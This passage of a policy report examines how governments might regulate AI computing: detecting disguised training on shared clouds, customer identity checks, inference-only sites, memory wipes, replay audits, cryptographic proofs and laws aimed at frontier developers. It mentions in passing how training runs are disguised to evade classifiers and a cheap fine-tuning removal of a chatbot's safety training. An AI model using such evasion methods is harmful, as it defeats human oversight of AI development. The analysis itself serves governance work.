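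| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, up to 8 chips at once | 98.2% accuracy, 3.1% false positives | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 ordinary recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one H200 running a small model | All 188 hidden training episodes found, one false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged |
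| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data only | At least 96% detected at a 1% false-alarm rate | 87% of runs detected within a day |
| Jiang and colleagues | Traffic from a production platform, including a 2,880-chip example | 100% of training jobs recognized | No reported test |

None of these results shows that a provider could catch an uncooperative customer at frontier scale. The researchers staged all the disguised training themselves. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, while a frontier developer uses tens of thousands. Jiang and colleagues had a much larger system, but its customers had come to train models and had no obvious reason to hide it. The team's software groups chips into jobs based on which ones communicate, and the study doesn't test whether it can tell training from inference.

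The experiments are still encouraging for a shared cloud. Someone who owns a chip could forge its readings, but a tenant usually controls only its own software, so an honest provider can trust the readings. When Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on kinds of disguise it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy averaged 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent with the disguises designed using knowledge of the classifier. It also did better with several chips than with one, and frontier training always uses many.

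Disguising a training run can also make it slower and more expensive. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the most successful disguise escaped detection for a day in 13 percent of runs. When they tried it on a small model, training needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has tested this disguise on a run of 10²⁶ operations, but if the increase were the same, it would add about $480 million to the $520 million rent calculated earlier.

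Kimpson's method has an advantage for honest firms because it needs no examples of forbidden work. It starts from recordings of the operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. But when Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor flagged 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A cloud customer that changed its software every week might set off alarms each time until someone made new recordings. And if an operator trained a model during the recordings, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

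Small error rates also add up across many chips. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to establish a reliable rate, but if each of the chatbot firm's 50,000 chips produced false alarms that often, the firm would generate about 5,700 an hour. A provider would therefore have to look for alarms on thousands of chips at once, which is what frontier training would cause. A meter for the whole building avoids this problem, but it can't identify the tenant, and other machinery with a regular cycle can trigger it.

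Some jobs don't fit either class. Reinforcement learning, for example, alternates between inference, in which a model generates many answers, and training, in which the developer updates the model's weights according to how good those answers were.

### False alarms among honest customers

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to customers doing work that a rule is meant to catch. The provider's test catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

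| | Test all 10,000 accounts | Test only the 200 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 10 | 10 |
| Other accounts tested | 9,990 | 190 |
| False alarms | About 200 | About 4 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 5% | About 70% |

Without the filter, about 19 of every 20 alarms from a test that is 98 percent accurate concern an innocent customer. The targets are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false alarms than correct ones. Heim and colleagues warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high for practical use, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

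Filtering by size fully protects the 9,800 smaller accounts but not the honest large customers. Each of the 190 innocent large accounts still has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm every time the provider runs the test. If the provider tested them daily and the errors were independent, about 86 of them (45 percent) would have at least one false alarm within 30 days. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same few customers whose legitimate work looks like training.

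The table also assumes that all 10 targets are among the largest accounts. If three of them rented less, or divided their work among several accounts, the provider would miss all three however good its test was. Banks face the same problem when customers split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard format, so that regulators can compare a customer's use of several clouds. A filter by size would also miss small jobs that matter, such as the $200 removal of Llama 2 Chat's safety training.

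The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. The chatbot firm could answer a few questions in an afternoon, but if its provider suspended the account first, millions of users would lose the service. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a provider can adjust its classifier to raise fewer alarms. The classifier would then miss more hidden training, so a regulator and a provider may want different settings.

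### Who is behind an account

Know-your-customer checks avoid the technical problem of classifying workloads, but they only establish who is paying. Providers already collect names, bank details and sometimes copies of government identity documents. They can also see where users log in from, though a determined customer can fake much of this information. For customers that want enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, in which a bank may commission an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a high-risk client. The expense of such a report would be out of proportion to the insurer's $60,000 a week but small next to the chatbot firm's $47 million.

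Resellers make identification harder. A reseller rents capacity from a large provider and sells it on in smaller amounts, so hundreds of small customers may appear as one big customer in the provider's records. If the provider counts their use together, it could put ordinary businesses in the strategic category, but if it ignores the combined use, it could miss a single large tenant. The provider has to rely on the reseller's own checks, as it does for the ownership questions in the November 2026 rule.

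Shared accounts also make it hard to tell users apart within a single organization. Several hundred researchers may use one university contract, so knowing that the university pays doesn't identify who started a particular job. A provider could require individual logins for jobs above a certain size without affecting small users. A company may also open many accounts, and the provider then needs ownership records to add up their usage.

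These checks suit customers that rent machines for weeks. *Beyond Training* notes that identity checks on inference would have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many sent automatically by other software. The company that provides a model may have no direct relationship with the people who use the model.

### The 2024 American proposal

The United States has considered making cloud providers identify foreign customers since before the current AI boom. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) reported in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* that President Trump ordered the Commerce Department on January 19, 2021, to write such rules for providers of rented computing infrastructure. His order was a response to foreign hackers rather than AI developers. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty for providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

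In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposal that combined the two, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Security Magazine, it would also have required foreign resellers to run identification programs and allowed the Commerce Department to restrict certain foreigners' access to American clouds.

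The proposal targeted hackers as well as AI developers, so its identity checks would have covered many more customers than a rule for frontier training needs to. A foreign shop renting a server for its website would have had to identify itself, just as a laboratory renting 10,000 accelerators would. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of covered services lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identification program would require. Both complaints seem fair. A small provider that can't tell how much checking is enough will tend either to check everyone or to turn foreign customers away.

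The Commerce Department's proposed rule was still not final in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It doesn't appear to have become final since. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that mandated the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order he issued in 2021.

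If the proposal had become law, it would have covered part of what the November 2026 rule leaves out. A Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s in Virginia would at least have had to identify itself. Heim and colleagues would extend the record keeping to domestic customers that use computing at frontier scale, because an American company can also produce a dangerous model. They would exempt the great majority of customers, which is closer to the aim of zoning than the proposal's check on every foreign customer.

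### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring a few large companies would raise fewer personal privacy problems than monitoring everyone. Heim and colleagues point out that European data protection law protects individuals much more strictly than companies. But companies also have secrets, and cloud customers usually don't tell their provider how they divide a training job among machines, since rivals could learn from it. Jiang and colleagues' software infers this division from network traffic and reconstructs the timing of each step with an error below 0.3 percent. They built it to find faults, but the same information could help a provider that also develops AI to compete with its customers.

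Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the classifier never sees a customer's data, code or weights. That is probably right for nine readings a second apart, but earlier studies cited by Gargiulo and Kulp used more detailed physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A regulator could limit this risk by forbidding providers to record more detail than the classifier needs. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 of their measurements.

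Heim and colleagues mainly propose limiting who receives the records. Governments would get totals that identify no one, while providers would keep the details and hand them over only when the law required it. Governments can use national totals for planning but not to tell whether a particular company broke a rule, so providers must still keep detailed records, which someone could steal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes storing short codes computed from a data center's traffic, so that an inspector could later compare them with what the operator had declared.

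An independent auditor could examine the measurements and tell the regulator only whether the customer had followed the rules, so the government would learn no commercial secrets. If the auditor also collected the data, a provider that competes with the customer would learn none either. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would let the auditor do this, but they expect it to require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Customers would also have to trust the auditor, whose staff might later work for a rival.

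Confidential computing could reduce the need for trust. The customer's job runs in a protected part of the hardware that the provider can't look into, and the hardware issues a signed statement about what ran there. A customer could in principle prove that it had used a certain model, or had left out a certain kind of data, without revealing the model or the data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought this needed more development before providers could offer it for governance. If anyone ever had a reason to ask a firm like the insurer about its 64 chips, this would be the best way for it to answer.

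### What inference platforms already control

Companies that sell access to finished models already control much of what happens on their services. *Beyond Training* examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, using evidence from four vendors. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A government that wanted to regulate inference could therefore build on existing products.

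The ratings of these 15 controls show only that the technology exists, not that it is ready to enforce a law. *Beyond Training* finds that it works against ordinary users when the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 controls is adequate against a company backed by a state's resources. A user can also remove restrictions that a developer trained into a model by fine-tuning it, although controls on the platform itself may survive. The ratings involve some judgment. A second person rated seven of the controls, agreeing exactly on five and giving slightly more pessimistic ratings to the other two.

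The study covers major commercial providers, so it provides little evidence about models that people run on their own machines. Strict controls on platforms could encourage some users to move to open models, where nobody checks them. Examining individual requests would also reveal what people ask a chatbot about their health or business. Existing US and EU thresholds apply to training and put no duties on inference. The chatbot firm benefits from that gap today, and so do its customers, because no rule based on computing power gives anyone a reason to read their questions.

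## Keeping inference and training on separate sites

A government could avoid sorting jobs on a shared cloud by designating some data centers as inference-only. Operators of these sites could run finished models but not train new ones, and inspectors would use technical checks to confirm this. Commercial services could continue there while developers trained new models at fewer, more closely monitored sites.

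Having a provider classify its customers' jobs works only if the provider is honest. Researchers who design inference-only sites usually assume a dishonest operator, because they are planning for agreements between rival countries. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cooperate to break the rules. A domestic regulator could rely on weaker checks, since it can also fine a company, demand its records and question its staff.

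### What Plan A allows

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, explains that the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing chips and move them to licensed data centers called "whitesites". Each side's auditors could inspect these sites. The group estimates that the countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

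AI companies would still train models and sell them to businesses, but they would train them only at the monitored sites and only up to a shared ceiling on capability. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and customers everywhere could use the resulting models. Businesses would therefore keep their current services and get better ones over time, though probably later than in an unrestrained race. In the mid-2030s, the ceiling would stay near the level of the most gifted people while researchers worked on making more capable systems safe.

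Once AI greatly speeds up economic growth, governments in the scenario also impose a much broader restriction, confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A manufacturer that used AI to develop and build new products might have to move its factory, even if it had followed every rule on computing.

The ceiling would also make it difficult for companies to plan. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response, objects that the plan explains at length how governments would see all use of computing but gives no procedures for making decisions. If nobody knows how the two governments will agree to raise the ceiling, a company can't tell when it may sell a product that needs a better model.

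### What the MIRI draft allows

The MIRI draft agreement, published in November 2025, is stricter about new models. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, perhaps for decades, and a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues want existing AI services to continue, so inspectors would first check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections and permit more uses.

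Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many ordinary companies. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and could use only approved methods. The draft makes exceptions for safe, specialized AI such as self-driving cars, but restricts research into better algorithms for general AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

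The table shows how both regimes would apply to the four invented customers, assuming that only the start-up's own fine-tuning counts toward the thresholds, not the original training of the open model.

| Invented customer | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, 64 H100s | Runs its claims model at an audited site | Runs its claims model at a monitored facility |
| Start-up, 1,000 H100s | Fine-tunes at an audited site, below the ceiling | Needs approval for its 5.4 × 10²³ operations |
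| Chatbot firm, 50,000 H100s | Serves any model below the ceiling | Serves existing models |
| Frontier developer, 100,000 H100s | Trains new models up to the ceiling | Can't train at frontier scale |

Neither regime forbids the insurer's work, but an insurer that owns its 64 chips couldn't keep them in its own building. Under the American rule on rented computing, the same company wouldn't have had to do anything unless it had Chinese owners. An insurer that already rents from a large cloud provider would notice much less, because the provider would deal with the inspectors.

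### Limiting traffic between racks

A rack is a cabinet of connected servers. When developers train a large model across many racks, the racks keep exchanging changes to the model's weights. Racks that serve customers mostly receive questions and send answers. A limit on the traffic entering and leaving each rack would therefore slow training much more than inference.

For a model with a trillion weights of one byte each, a full update is one terabyte. Sending it out of the rack at 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours. In ordinary training, racks may exchange updates every second or few, so a run that depended on full exchanges would practically stop.

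Text needs far less bandwidth. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives an informal estimate based on Google, which processed about 480 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a month and had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s. At about 100 H100-equivalents per rack, each rack would receive about 20 kilobytes of text per second. Google surely used many of those chips for other work, so a rack that did only inference would handle more. Even ten times as much text would use 2 percent of a limit of 10 megabytes per second.

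| Limit per rack | Time to send a one-terabyte update | Share of the limit used by text at 20 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 20% |
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 0.2% |
| 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 0.002% |

Under the limit, a rack would also need the same 28 hours to load a finished one-terabyte model. This would be a problem for a provider that switches its racks between models as demand changes during the day. Inspectors could allow a faster connection to a store of approved models, but they would then have to guard the store.

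Video is harder to accommodate. If one viewer's stream takes 5 megabits a second, a rack limited to 10 megabytes (80 megabits) a second can send only 16 streams at a time. That may be enough for a slow video generator, but not for a fast one. Incoming video causes the same difficulty for software that monitors a screen or controls a robot.

Inspectors could also restrict the direction in which data moves between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a data center in which some chips hold a model's early layers and others hold its later ones, with data moving only from early to late. Inference could continue, but training needs a backward pass, which sends data from later layers to earlier ones. The operator would probably need custom networking equipment, and it's unclear how easily someone could evade the check.

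Simple traffic limits need less new technology, but their effect on frontier training is uncertain because researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, and few have tested them at frontier scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the growing success of training spread over many small clusters among the challenges for verification. A limit that now seems to prevent frontier training without restricting business use might therefore need tightening later.

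### Wiping the memory

A training run builds up its results in the machines' memory over days or weeks. If an operator regularly erased the memory and reloaded only approved models, any progress from an undeclared training run would be lost.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to prove that an operator has erased a machine's memory. An inspector sends a starting value, from which the machine calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly must have stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

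Amodo Design tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and ran tests on H200 hardware. Scaling up from the results, the firm estimates that wiping a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without disks and could take more than 24 hours with 15 terabytes of disk storage. The disk in the test wrote data at only about 160 megabytes a second on average, a small fraction of its advertised speed. The wiping times are estimates, not measurements of a full rack, and the firm still needs a way to wipe network switches, which have their own memory.

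A 43-minute wipe every day would put a site out of service for 3 percent of the time, plus the time needed to reload the models. A 24-hour wipe every week would put it out of service for 14 percent of the time. Operators would have to wipe all connected machines together, so the chatbot firm couldn't keep its service running by wiping one rack at a time and would need spare capacity at another site. Keeping the disks away from the chips could shorten the wipe and save customers' records from erasure, but operators would have to redesign their sites.

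### Replaying a sample of the work

Traffic limits and memory wipes make training harder, but they don't show an inspector what a site has computed. Cankaya's design also lets inspectors check the work. Devices called network taps observe the traffic between machines and calculate a short code for each piece. The inspector receives the codes, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks random samples, and an isolated computer at the site reruns the declared model on the recorded inputs. If the outputs and codes match, the declared model did the work.

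Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of outputs. If 1 percent of a site's outputs came from something other than the declared model, a random check of 300 outputs would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the site had produced a million outputs or a billion. Finding a share of 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. Cankaya's target is for the whole system, which nobody has built, to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

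Replay also requires the second run to match the first. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes the next word the model produces. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by using whole numbers, so that machines following the procedure get identical results. The paper presents the system as a basis for audits, not as a protocol tested against dishonest operators. A commercial provider that updates its software every week would have to make sure that replay still worked after each update.

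Cankaya points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether someone cheated or a stray cosmic ray flipped a bit, and recommends that both sides agree beforehand on how to investigate. Customers have a strong interest in such an agreement, because a hospital or a bank couldn't rely on a site that had to shut down after every mismatch.

The design keeps confidential data in the building and gives inspectors only a result in an agreed format. But the isolated computer processes real customer data, which could include the insurer's medical claims. The records could also help enforce rules unrelated to training. Cankaya wants them to be detailed enough to show whether customers use approved models for forbidden purposes, and wants inspectors to be able to change the criteria without new hardware. A government could therefore install the system to rule out training and later use it to police business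 customers. An agreement could limit what inspectors may check, but a later government might change it.

The equipment is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a schematic design for the taps and leaves the problem of undeclared machines to other methods. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open questions about splitting optical signals and manufacturing taps that can handle enough traffic, and calls for a first demonstration limited to inference.

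*Introducing Plan A* estimates that preparing the monitoring technology will take one to two years. That looks optimistic, because a status report by Amodo Design rated 13 of 17 necessary engineering projects as not started or not on track. This count is second-hand, taken from *Fides*, an open-source test version of a tap. But the one-to-two-year estimate isn't neutral, since its author has recommended grants to organizations building the technology.

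### Testing for separate jobs

Replay can confirm which program ran, but someone still has to decide whether it counts as training. Inspectors could keep a list of approved models and software. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that would let developers keep their methods confidential. The test is whether the work is compartmentalized, meaning that it divides into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation.

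A chatbot reply depends only on the approved model and a small input, even when the input includes a very long document, because a million tokens take up only about 2 megabytes. A model trained on a trillion tokens depends on about 2 terabytes of data, a million times as much. Each training step also needs the current weights, which take up another terabyte in the earlier example. The limits could therefore leave ample room for inference and still be far too tight for frontier training.

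Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center couldn't pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with a training method designed to pass them. If they are right, these checks would suit commercial firms better than a review of their software, because a firm could change its models and code without explaining them to an inspector. The claim is still theoretical. A trial at a busy commercial site would give a better estimate of the cost and of how often honest customers exceed the limits.

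### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data behind it. For instance, an operator could keep an approved model's weights secret while proving that the model produced a certain answer. Inspectors wouldn't need a trusted computer inside the site, but producing a proof takes much more computing than producing the answer.

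Sampling could help here too. By an informal calculation, if a proof needs a million times as much computing as the answer it covers, proving one answer in a billion would add only 0.1 percent to the site's work. The real overhead could be much higher, because an answer late in a long conversation depends on all the earlier text, which the proof must also cover.

Newer methods need less computation because they prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The operator commits to a record of the computation, then reveals selected values for checking. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the computation into pieces and proves a sample of them, for models ranging from GPT-2 to one with 70 billion weights. Its proofs allow for some rounding, and the paper doesn't show that every result within the allowed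 range would produce the same text.

These methods don't yet give a commercial provider all the privacy it needs. *Sable* (2026) proves that an output is exactly right, but the current version works only for models with public weights. Anyone checking a batch of its proofs also needs all the prompts and outputs. The developers plan to add zero-knowledge layers that would hide the weights. *Seal, Then Sample* likewise treats the prompt and the answer as public. A company that must keep its model and its customers' data secret would have to wait for more private methods or rely on replay.

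Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make verification at training sites less intrusive as well, by letting a developer show that it had followed the rules for a training run without handing over its data or methods. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) dispute the common view that such proofs are impractical at frontier scale.

### Commercial work that fits badly

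Many cloud companies fine-tune models for their clients, which counts as training. The start-up could do its three weeks of fine-tuning at a training site and then move the result to an inference-only site. But if inspectors kept a list of approved models, they would have to add the new version before anyone could use it. A provider with thousands of clients might need to register thousands of models, many with new versions every month.

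A regulator could allow a limited amount of fine-tuning at sites that mainly do inference. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, each data center has one dominant workload along with smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, and the method is meant to identify the dominant one. Small jobs for clients might therefore not change how a site is classified from its power use, though power readings couldn't show who ordered the jobs or why.

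Cryptographic records could support a more precise allowance for fine-tuning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a client can rerun selected parts of a fine-tuning job inside protected hardware and compare the results with the provider's records. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines proofs of individual steps into one proof that the job used permitted data and stayed within quotas. Inspectors could adapt such methods to confirm that a job was as small as the provider declared. Until then, separating the sites will inconvenience companies that adapt models more than those that use them unchanged.

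Models that keep learning conflict with this separation, which assumes that a model is finished before it is used. A fraud detector or a recommender system may adjust its weights using each day's transactions. A memory wipe would delete those adjustments, and replay with the old weights would produce mismatches. Some businesses could instead store new information as text and give it to an unchanged model with each question. That works well for a customer's preferences, but less well when the model has to learn a new skill.

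An exemption for small training jobs would solve much of this. The MIRI draft requires no approval for runs below 10²² operations. At 30 percent utilization, the insurer could retrain its claims model on all 64 chips for about six days before reaching that limit, which is probably longer than it needs. The chips would still have to be in a monitored facility.

Separate sites would also prevent providers from filling quiet hours with training. If the chatbot firm's chips were idle 30 percent of the time, about $14 million of its $47 million weekly rent would go to unused capacity. The firm could sell some of that time, but perhaps not all of it, to customers whose inference isn't urgent, such as a publisher translating old books.

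### Inference as an input to new models

The boundary between inference and training is becoming less meaningful because developers increasingly use inference to make new models. Reinforcement learning depends on answers the model generates, and developers also train models on synthetic data written by other models. Generating these answers and data is inference, so an inference-only site could do much of the computing for a new model even if the weights were updated elsewhere.

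Longer reasoning is a different problem because it can make a site's models more capable without changing any weights. Scher and colleagues saw OpenAI's o-series reasoning models as an early sign of this. They thought their agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could undermine it. They also wrote that governments would need to control inference if an existing model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Those controls would be more invasive than controls on training.

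Large-scale inference may also become harder to recognize. According to *Beyond Training*, newer models that activate only some of their weights for each request need less traffic between machines, so frontier inference looks more like routine inference. Operators can also spread frontier inference over many sites. The paper's fallback is to govern the chips themselves. Ordinary businesses use the same chips, so this would bring back the problem that separate sites were supposed to solve.

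How much the objection matters depends partly on how companies divide their computing between training and inference, and public evidence on this is poor. The vendors' estimates that put inference at 80 to 90 percent are at least five years old. In a report on American energy infrastructure, Anthropic expects that in 2028 frontier training will need data centers of 5 gigawatts and the country's AI will need at least 50 gigawatts in total. If five developers each ran one such data center, training sites would account for half of those 50 gigawatts.

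Those numbers are forecasts by a company that wants more power plants, and they measure electricity rather than operations. They also don't separate answers for customers from answers that developers generate to train another model. AI companies don't normally publish how many answers they generate for training, which would show how much of a new model's development could take place at inference-only sites.

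### Why separation might still help

Generated data can't improve a model's weights until someone trains on it. If almost all large-scale training took place at monitored sites, inspectors there could ask where the data came from and how much computing went into generating it. They could then count that computing toward the training run, even if it was done elsewhere. Commercial inference wouldn't count unless a developer used its outputs for training.

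This reply depends on finding nearly all the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests looking for them with satellite images, suppliers' records and searches for hidden rooms. Even so, the AI Futures Project assumes that a country might hide 1.5 percent of its computing power, and calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Scher and colleagues cite research that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. The MIRI draft restricts algorithm research for this reason, and Plan A also tries to slow such research.

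A limit on capability depends less on the line between inference and training. Under Plan A, governments would judge a model by what it can do, however its developer made it. They would still have to decide how long a model may reason during a test, since the same weights can pass or fail depending on how much computing they use. If the limit also applied in daily use, the chatbot firm might have to cut short its model's reasoning on paying customers' questions.

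## Regulating the company instead of the infrastructure

Inspecting sites and classifying jobs both require checking many machines to find the few that matter. A government that only wants to regulate frontier developers could instead write a law for those companies and leave the infrastructure unclassified. The insurer's provider would then have no reason to check what the 64 chips were being used for.

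### The argument for regulating developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They compare their approach with rules for models and rules for uses, not with infrastructure zoning, but much of their argument applies to that comparison too.

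Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. At the rental prices used earlier, the hypothetical frontier developer would spend that much on computing alone in about 11 weeks. The chatbot firm pays about $2.4 billion a year for its chips but uses them only to serve customers, so the rule would not cover it.

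Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that the trigger could be spending on computing rather than on research. If that spending included inference, the chatbot firm would have the same duties as a frontier developer without having trained a model. To spare commercial services, lawmakers would have to count only computing used for development. They would again have to separate training from inference, though an accountant could do much of this from a company's books.

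### Doubts about drawing the line at a model

The paper's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its supporters meant that figure to roughly capture the generation after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations. Both models also relied on longer reasoning, which a training threshold doesn't cover.

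Training computation is also getting harder to define. Pre-training once accounted for roughly 99 percent of it, but by mid-2025 observers put later stages such as reinforcement learning at 10 to 20 percent. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a legislature would have to settle:

- If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use become training?
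- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, does the law cover a cheap new model built on that design?

They worry that each of these questions has several reasonable answers, so two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether it covers a given model. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit training practices to stop them.

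A law could apply to developers whose models have certain dangerous abilities, such as a strong tendency to deceive. But a developer that found such an ability would then come under the law, which gives it a reason not to look. The public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these risks, so discouraging them from looking could do real damage.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own a very capable model that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, and the two could be dangerous together. A rule for individual models wouldn't cover any of these risks.

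Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law mostly regulates the bank rather than its financial products, because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs as products, because a drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks works well for a chatbot that its developer hosts and updates, but less well for open models, because a developer can't recall or monitor weights it has published.

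Regulating the company would also simplify disclosure. If developers must report on each new model, someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned version or a combination of existing models counts as new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on the dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and separately before any major decision that might increase the danger.

Rules on how AI is used would probably be the worst option for ordinary businesses. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required many companies to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment if they used AI in decisions about insurance, banking or hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could even have applied to advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. The insurer would have had much more to do under that bill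 than under the American rule on rented computing.

The paper leaves open how heavy the duties should be. They could range from publishing safety information to something like the constant supervision of nuclear power plants. The paper also says that a rule for the largest companies would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller ones, and that it has no very good answer for that case.

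### Where current laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies a computing threshold to individual models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

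The frontier developer's 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about four days, while the start-up's 1,000 would need more than a year. Because of this gap, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* considers training thresholds a good way to spare small companies, universities and individual researchers from regulation.

Three American states combine a model test with a company test. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting companies under common control, and must meet heavier duties.

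| Law or proposal | Computing condition | Money condition | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue for heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
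| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal |

In California, even a frontier developer with little revenue must publish a short report when it releases a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly give the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

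The insurer and the chatbot firm have no obligations under the state laws, because neither trains a frontier model. The start-up's fine-tuned model could count as one if the open model it started from took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, because all three laws count the original training along with the fine-tuning. But in California and New York the obligations depend on how much computing the developer itself used or intends to use, and the start-up's 5.4 × 10²³ operations are far too few. Illinois's looser wording probably means the same thing, but a cautious start-up would want a lawyer to confirm that.

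### Revenue as a measure of size

The revenue test protects young companies, but revenue is a poor guide to the scale of research. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing wouldn't count as large, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. If it used the model only internally, it wouldn't have to publish the short report either, because that duty begins when a model is released.

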